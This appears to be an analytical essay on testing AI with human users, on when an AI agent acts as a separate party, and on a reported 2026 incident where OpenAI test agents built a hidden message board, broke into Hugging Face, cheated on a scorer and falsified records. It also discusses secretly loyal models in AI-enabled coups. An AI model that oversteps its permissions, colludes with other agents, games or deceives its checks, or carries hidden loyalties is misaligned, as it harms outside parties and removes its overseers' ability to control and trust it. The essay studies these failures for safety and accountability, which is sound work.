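The laboratory trial offers governments little reassurance. The researchers made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials, but the participants were beginners with eight weeks and year-old habits of using AI. Averages also hide the few people who succeed, and they matter most. Even if none of the 77 people with AI had finished, the true success rate could still be 3.8%, which would mean 38 successes if 1,000 people tried. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

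*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out a protocol on volunteers, takes the more radical view that the difficulty of such trials means formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies. It recommends that they instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. The 22 steps in Hong's trial show how useful such detail can be. But Paskov and colleagues report that uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about whether to release a model, and the people making those decisions also need to know how large the effect is.

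### Is safety a property of a model?

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without saying who will use it and where. Their best example is the phishing email, which is an attack only because it links to a fake web page that isn't in the model's input. A model could refuse to help with such attacks only by refusing to write ordinary office emails too. Similarly, a model can't distinguish homework from other essay questions.

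If they are right, a model could get a perfect score for refusing dangerous requests and criminals could still use it every day. They accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and that developers should train models to refuse to produce them. Their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents. They think it makes sense to test models on their own for wrong answers to questions about elections.

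The essay recommends measuring marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing models and other technology. This changes the baseline against which an uplift trial compares a new model. Suppose 10% of novices succeed at some dangerous task with the internet, 20% with last year's model and 22% with this year's. The new model's uplift is 12 points against the internet but only two against last year's model, which people can already use. Two points is the right figure for judging what this release will add. But if ten releases each add two points, they will add 20 in total, even though no single release looked dangerous. Regulators therefore need both baselines.

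Narayanan and Kapoor also criticised an OpenAI study that compared people looking for biological information with and without its model. They praised it for giving both groups internet access, but pointed out that an attacker needs a laboratory, equipment and materials as well as a few hours of searching. The trial by Hong and colleagues came much closer to the work an attacker would have to do, but it doesn't show whether AI can help someone acquire a laboratory, because the participants already had one.

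Cullen's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), agrees with many of these points but objects to the blanket claim. He thinks that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that choosing between them takes skill. The disagreement is smaller than it looks from the titles, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that testing and training models for safety is not useless. Training a model to refuse the most blatant requests may stop criminals who make little effort, though it won't stop a patient one who asks for harmless-looking pieces.

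A bigger problem is that the essay's examples assume a person who withholds the context from the model and carries out the plan themselves. An agent that builds the false web page, writes the email and sends it has seen everything that makes the email an attack. A developer could reasonably test whether such an agent refuses.

### Proposals for testing people and AI together

Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of testing, the first of which keeps tests of the model alone. Developers would use these quick, cheap tests to screen for basic abilities. While designing how the model works with people, they would use stand-ins for real users, such as simulated ones. They would save trials with real participants for systems close to release, or for establishing how well people and AI do in a new field.

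Besides the quality of the result, they want to measure how much time and mental effort the work took, how consistent and original it was, and whether the person learned anything. They also want to measure whether the person relied on the AI when it was right, and how well the person and the AI understood each other and recovered from mistakes.

Their suggested pilot would use real bugs in public software projects. Programmers would work alone or with an AI, either side by side or by handing tasks over, and the AI would also work alone. Every programmer would take a test without AI before and after. This design could measure augmentation, synergy and loss of skill together, which few of the experiments described so far have done.

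Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) make a similar proposal under the name of "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. The organisers would specify who the people are, what they and the AI can see and do, and how to score the result. On its project page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* summarises the idea as a production function:

Y = f(K, L)

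Here Y is performance, K is the amount of computing and L is minutes of human time. The model alone scores f(K, 0), a person alone scores f(0, L), and the pair scores f(K, L). Suppose a model alone solves 60 problems out of 100. With ten minutes of a person's time per problem, the pair solves 70, and with 20 minutes it solves 73. The first ten minutes add an average of one solved problem per minute, and the next ten add 0.3. A manager could use these figures to decide how long people should spend on each problem, or whether to spend money on more computing instead. If the score fell to 68 at 20 minutes, the extra ten minutes would be making performance worse.

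This measure is more informative than a single score for a human-AI team, which tends to be lower than the score the better of the two would get alone. But it counts everyone's minutes equally, although an expert may achieve as much in ten minutes as a beginner does in an hour. According to the project page, the group's own evaluations are still in preparation.

### Cost, variety and speed

Kulveit and colleagues expect critics to object that a developer can run thousands of exam questions overnight, while a trial with people needs ethical approval, participants and weeks of work. They reply that researchers could share platforms, recruit online and use simulated users for some of the early testing. They accept that simulated users lack much of the bias, tiredness and variety of real ones, and would use them only for screening. The experience of Bean and colleagues makes even that doubtful,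 because a simulation is of little use for screening if its results are unrelated to those of real patients.

Another complaint about trials with people is that participants vary so much that nobody can reproduce the results. Random assignment and larger samples deal with much of this problem. The trials are also partly meant to measure that variation. A hospital with both trusting and sceptical radiologists needs to know how well each group performs with an AI program.

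The most serious objection is that the results go out of date. The trial by Hong and colleagues ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. Two of the three companies released new models while it was running. Experts told Paskov and colleagues that researchers could keep saved versions of models and share standard tasks and baselines. These measures would make trials easier to interpret and cheaper to repeat, but a trial of a saved model may still describe a model that most people have stopped using. Three of the 16 studies the experts discussed were not expected to be published at all, for commercial or security reasons.

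Developers can't run an eight-week trial for every release, so they need a way to decide when an old result no longer holds. They should repeat a trial when the model's own score jumps, and also when the way people use the model changes. The score alone isn't enough, because a redesigned chatbot that asks patients the right questions could help them far more, even if its medical knowledge stayed the same.

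### Matching the measurement to the question

Testing the model alone is right when no user stands between the model and the result. If a hospital's computers sent complete patient records straight to a model and acted on its answers, the 94.9% in the trial by Bean and colleagues would be closer to the figure the hospital needed than the 34.5%. The same is true of an agent that acts without approval, as some did in damaging ways in 2026. An agent with its own access to files, money and the internet doesn't depend on a user's skill the way a chatbot does. Testers should give it the tools and permissions it will have in use, because an agent that can only write text may behave differently once it can send payments.

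A simple rule is to test whoever or whatever will do the work, with the help they will have, and compare the result with what would happen otherwise.

| Question | What to test | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model know enough to be worth further testing? | The model alone | Earlier models, or a pass mark |
| Will it help our staff or patients? | People like them, using it | Similar people with their present tools |
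| Should we keep a person in the process? | The person and the model together | The model alone and the person alone |
| Will releasing it help attackers? | People of different skill levels, using it | The internet alone, and the internet with existing models |
| Can we let an agent act without approval? | The agent, with its real tools and permissions | The harm we are willing to accept |

The right test can change while the model stays the same. A bank might first have a clerk approve every payment an AI agent proposes, and later let the agent make small payments alone. Test results for the clerk and agent together would no longer apply to those payments, so the bank would have to test the agent by itself before making the change.

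## When does an AI system act as a separate party?

A bank that lets an AI agent make payments on its own still expects the agent to act for the bank. People who see AI as a rival think such an agent could start acting for itself. People who assess the joint system reply that whatever the agent does is the bank's doing. An English court faced a similar question about a servant in *Joel v Morison* (1834). The judge explained that a master must pay for an accident his servant causes while driving on the master's business, even after a detour, but not if the servant was "on a frolic of his own". A court can decide which applies by asking what the servant was doing and for whom, without a theory of the servant's mind.

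### Four tests

Writers on agency and responsibility suggest four tests of this kind for machines.

A person who sets a goal is usually responsible for how it is pursued, so it matters who set the goal. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because their makers may be unable to predict or control what the machines do.

A central question in AI safety is whether a system accepts correction. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues called an AI "corrigible" if it lets people change it or switch it off, even when its goal gives it a reason to resist.

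Someone must also be able to stop the AI system in time. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people could understand a machine and still react too slowly, like a driver who sees a wall too late to brake.

Finally, whether an AI system acts as a separate party may also depend on whose interests its actions serve. The law requires brokers and others who act for clients to put the client first. A broker who picks shares for the commission breaks that duty, even if the client asked for shares.

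| Test | Crane | Coding assistant | Long-running agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The operator, for each lift | The programmer, for each request | A person set the task, and the agent chooses the steps |
| Does it accept correction? | Yes, through the controls | Yes, the programmer deletes the suggestion | Usually, if the correction arrives before it finishes |
| Can anyone stop it in time? | Yes, unless the load is already falling | Yes, if nothing runs without approval | Only if someone or something is watching |
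| Whose interests does it serve? | Those of whoever hired it | The programmer's, and perhaps the seller's | The user's, unless it finds an easier way to satisfy the instruction |

Testing whether people can stop a system in time measures danger more than independence. Nobody can stop a falling load, but that doesn't make the crane a separate party. How an AI agent does on such tests also depends heavily on how people use it. If it takes an action every ten seconds and its user checks on it every two hours, it takes 720 actions between checks. An agent told to make a program pass its tests by Monday might delete the tests that fail, which would satisfy the instruction without helping anyone.

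The tests can give conflicting results, and each is a matter of degree. A system looks most like a separate party when an aim that no person gave it predicts its behaviour better than the wishes of the people running it do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended talk of a machine's goals on similar grounds.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) is the company's account of what went wrong. Two researchers from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Both reports were published on 26 August.

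OpenAI's staff chose to run the models with fewer safeguards than customers get, to see their full abilities. They launched tens of thousands of agents, some able to run for days, and told each one to break into a practice program using one specified weakness. They meant the agents to work without internet access or contact with each other. Nobody authorised the agents to communicate, go online or access another company's systems.

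About 1,200 agents found a shared place to leave messages anyway and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. From 11 July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained control of parts of its systems and obtained some private data.

The agents appear to have wanted a passing score. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the specified way. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them, and hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scorer worked. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it as a reason, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were produced, so the agents could have passed by submitting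 the ones they already had.

Those counts are uncertain because an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sorted the agents' written reasoning, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI received an alert about odd activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to the break-in the next day. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlighted the moment of discovery, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The attack had been over for a week by then. Many of the agents had stopped at the same moment early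 on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face had shut out the rest on 13 July.

### An end that no person chose

The essayist Venkatesh Rao describes two opposed ways to tell this story, as "an early outbreak of autonomous machine civilization" or as an ordinary security failure. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* is close to the first version. It calls the attack the first known case of a company losing control of its AIs so badly that they did something that would be a serious felony if a person did it.

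This reading explains the agents' persistence. A security flaw can explain how 700 agents got out, but not why they all went to Hugging Face. Many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, but carried on. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. One hesitated over harming a real company, then went ahead when another agent sent it permission and a six-minute deadline. Others gave up their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn about the scorer. A few considered alerting a person, but the investigators found none that tried.

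But the agents' goal came partly from OpenAI, which had told them to pass a test, and passing remained the main aim they stated. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents read the messages and refused to take part.

We can apply the test of correction only in part. The agents ignored their standing instructions, but nobody ordered them to stop during the attack, so we don't know whether they would have obeyed. Some agents ended their own runs early, which is hard to reconcile with Russell's argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. Someone who holds the rival view could reply that the argument applies to the group, as a bee may die defending its hive, but the group did little to protect itself from OpenAI. The agents tried to falsify records of their work, mainly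 to fool the scorer, and seldom wrote about deceiving people.

### An outcome that the company produced

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames the company's neglect of basic engineering. She thinks describing machines as having intentions lets OpenAI escape responsibility while making its products sound powerful.

The test's design supports her. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The agents had no approved way to report that a task was impossible.

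Training incentives probably contributed too. OpenAI found that agents increasingly tried to get round the limits of their environment during a training run that fed into the main model, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased during such a run.

Monitoring failed at several points. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes a missed warning in late May, about six weeks before the attack, when an OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. In early July the security team repaired the service that the agents had misused, without realising that it held a message board, and new agents soon built another board. OpenAI also had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the version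 of this software in use in late August would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, though the July version might have done worse.

This reading is incomplete, because the same mistakes would have done little harm with ordinary software. A spreadsheet doesn't look for a way out of a badly sealed test environment. The critics also disagree about how avoidable the incident was. Khlaaf says that good practice could have "perfectly prevented" it. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for failures that complex, tightly connected systems will eventually produce. If he was right, better engineering would make these incidents rarer but wouldn't end them.

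Outside investigators read the agents' messages and confirmed the main events. A writer for Lawfare complains that OpenAI's apology "doubles as an advertisement" for how advanced its models are. The suspicion is reasonable, but OpenAI's account can benefit the company and still be true.

OpenAI can still be liable if the agents are treated as a separate party. Under the traditional common-law rule, the keeper of an escaped tiger is liable for the injuries it causes, however carefully he locked the cage, even if the tiger had aims of its own. The two readings differ mainly on how to prevent another attack. If OpenAI's design produced this one, the company can fix its tests and monitoring. But those fixes will only delay further problems if the models will pursue unwanted ends under many designs.

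### What would separate the two readings

Researchers could rerun the test and change one condition at a time. They could make every task solvable, reward agents for reporting impossible tasks, or order agents to stop halfway through. The test design was the main cause of the attacks if they disappear once the tasks are solvable, but not if agents still look for ways around the rules. Agents continuing after a direct order to stop would be the strongest evidence for the rival view.

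OpenAI found in one comparison that its models' tendency to attack the systems around them could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get. That favours the joint-system reading, but the reduction is less reassuring when many agents are running. If 5% of 20,000 agents would otherwise attack, a 100-fold reduction would cut the number from 1,000 to ten. Even a few can matter, since at Hugging Face a single agent found the first way in and hundreds followed.

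According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigation at OpenAI covered neither question. Its terms limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. So the evidence about training comes from OpenAI alone. The company has also blocked its own researchers from using the main model, which is a sensible precaution but prevents anyone from rerunning the test with it.

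Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, which is evidence against blaming the behavior on one company's carelessness alone. But the leading companies train their models in similar ways, so this doesn't show that capable agents will do it regardless of how they are trained.

### Who takes the blame

When a joint system fails, the wrong person can get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver.

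After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed human error. The operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but the control room had no direct display of the water level, and the gauge they relied on was misleading. Aviation rules can also place the blame on a person when the equipment contributed to the failure. An American regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, while an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. When the two fail together, as on Air France 447, only the pilot can officially be said to have failed.

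In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Federal investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and that the Volvo's automatic braking was disabled while that software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, who had been looking down instead of at the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, but she had not designed her job, which required her to watch a car drive itself for hours.

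The operator doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault before the story became public, and that the operators had no way to see the malfunction.

The attack on Hugging Face had no operator at the controls. Khlaaf's complaint is almost the reverse of Elish's, since she thinks people are blaming the machines for what is the company's fault. In a future incident, there may well be a person between the company and the machine. Suppose a firm has a clerk approve 400 of an agent's actions an hour, or one every nine seconds. If one of them sends money to a fraudster, the records will show that the clerk approved it. The four tests are a fairer way to share out the blame, since they check whether the clerk could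 change the agent's goal, correct the agent or stop it in time.

### When people on both sides have AI

An agent may also serve someone who is using it against other people. It is then accurate to call this a contest, but both sides consist of people with AI. OpenAI expects many other models to match the abilities of the ones it tested soon, and warns that people may use them for deliberate attacks. The victim may not know at first whether a person directed the attack or an agent acted on its own. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the FBI before it knew who, or what, had done it.

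That confusion could be far more dangerous between states. If the agents had broken into a rival state's foreign ministry, the American government would have had to persuade that state that the software had been cheating in a test. This was the true explanation in July, but OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to discover it. A government that believes it is under attack may not wait that long. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to judge a warning of incoming American missiles, and correctly reported a false alarm. If rival states automated their responses to keep up with each other, they would remove the person who can make that judgment.

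AI could also help a small group take over its own country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Plotters, like the rulers of oil states, depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. The leaders of a coup in Moscow gave up in August 1991 after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building. If AI replaced soldiers and officials, plotters would need far fewer allies.

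Davidson and colleagues describe three ways to stage a coup with AI. A head of state could replace officials and troops with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into models that the army and the civil service later adopt, and models that help to build their successors could pass it on. The leaders of one AI project could also keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and strategy. Nobody has carried out such a coup, and today's AI can't replace an army. Secret loyalties are a more immediate worry, because an army might adopt a model for paperwork years before it trusts one with weapons.

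In such a coup, the AI does not have to be a separate party. A person sets the goal, and the AI accepts that person's corrections. The obedience that makes AI less likely to become a rival therefore makes it more useful to a dictator, unless the right to correct it is shared. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, outside auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and several independent bodies to have access to the strongest systems. But every extra body with access is another place from which criminals or a foreign state could steal the system. A government that restricts access to a few trusted people to prevent theft makes a coup easier for those few.
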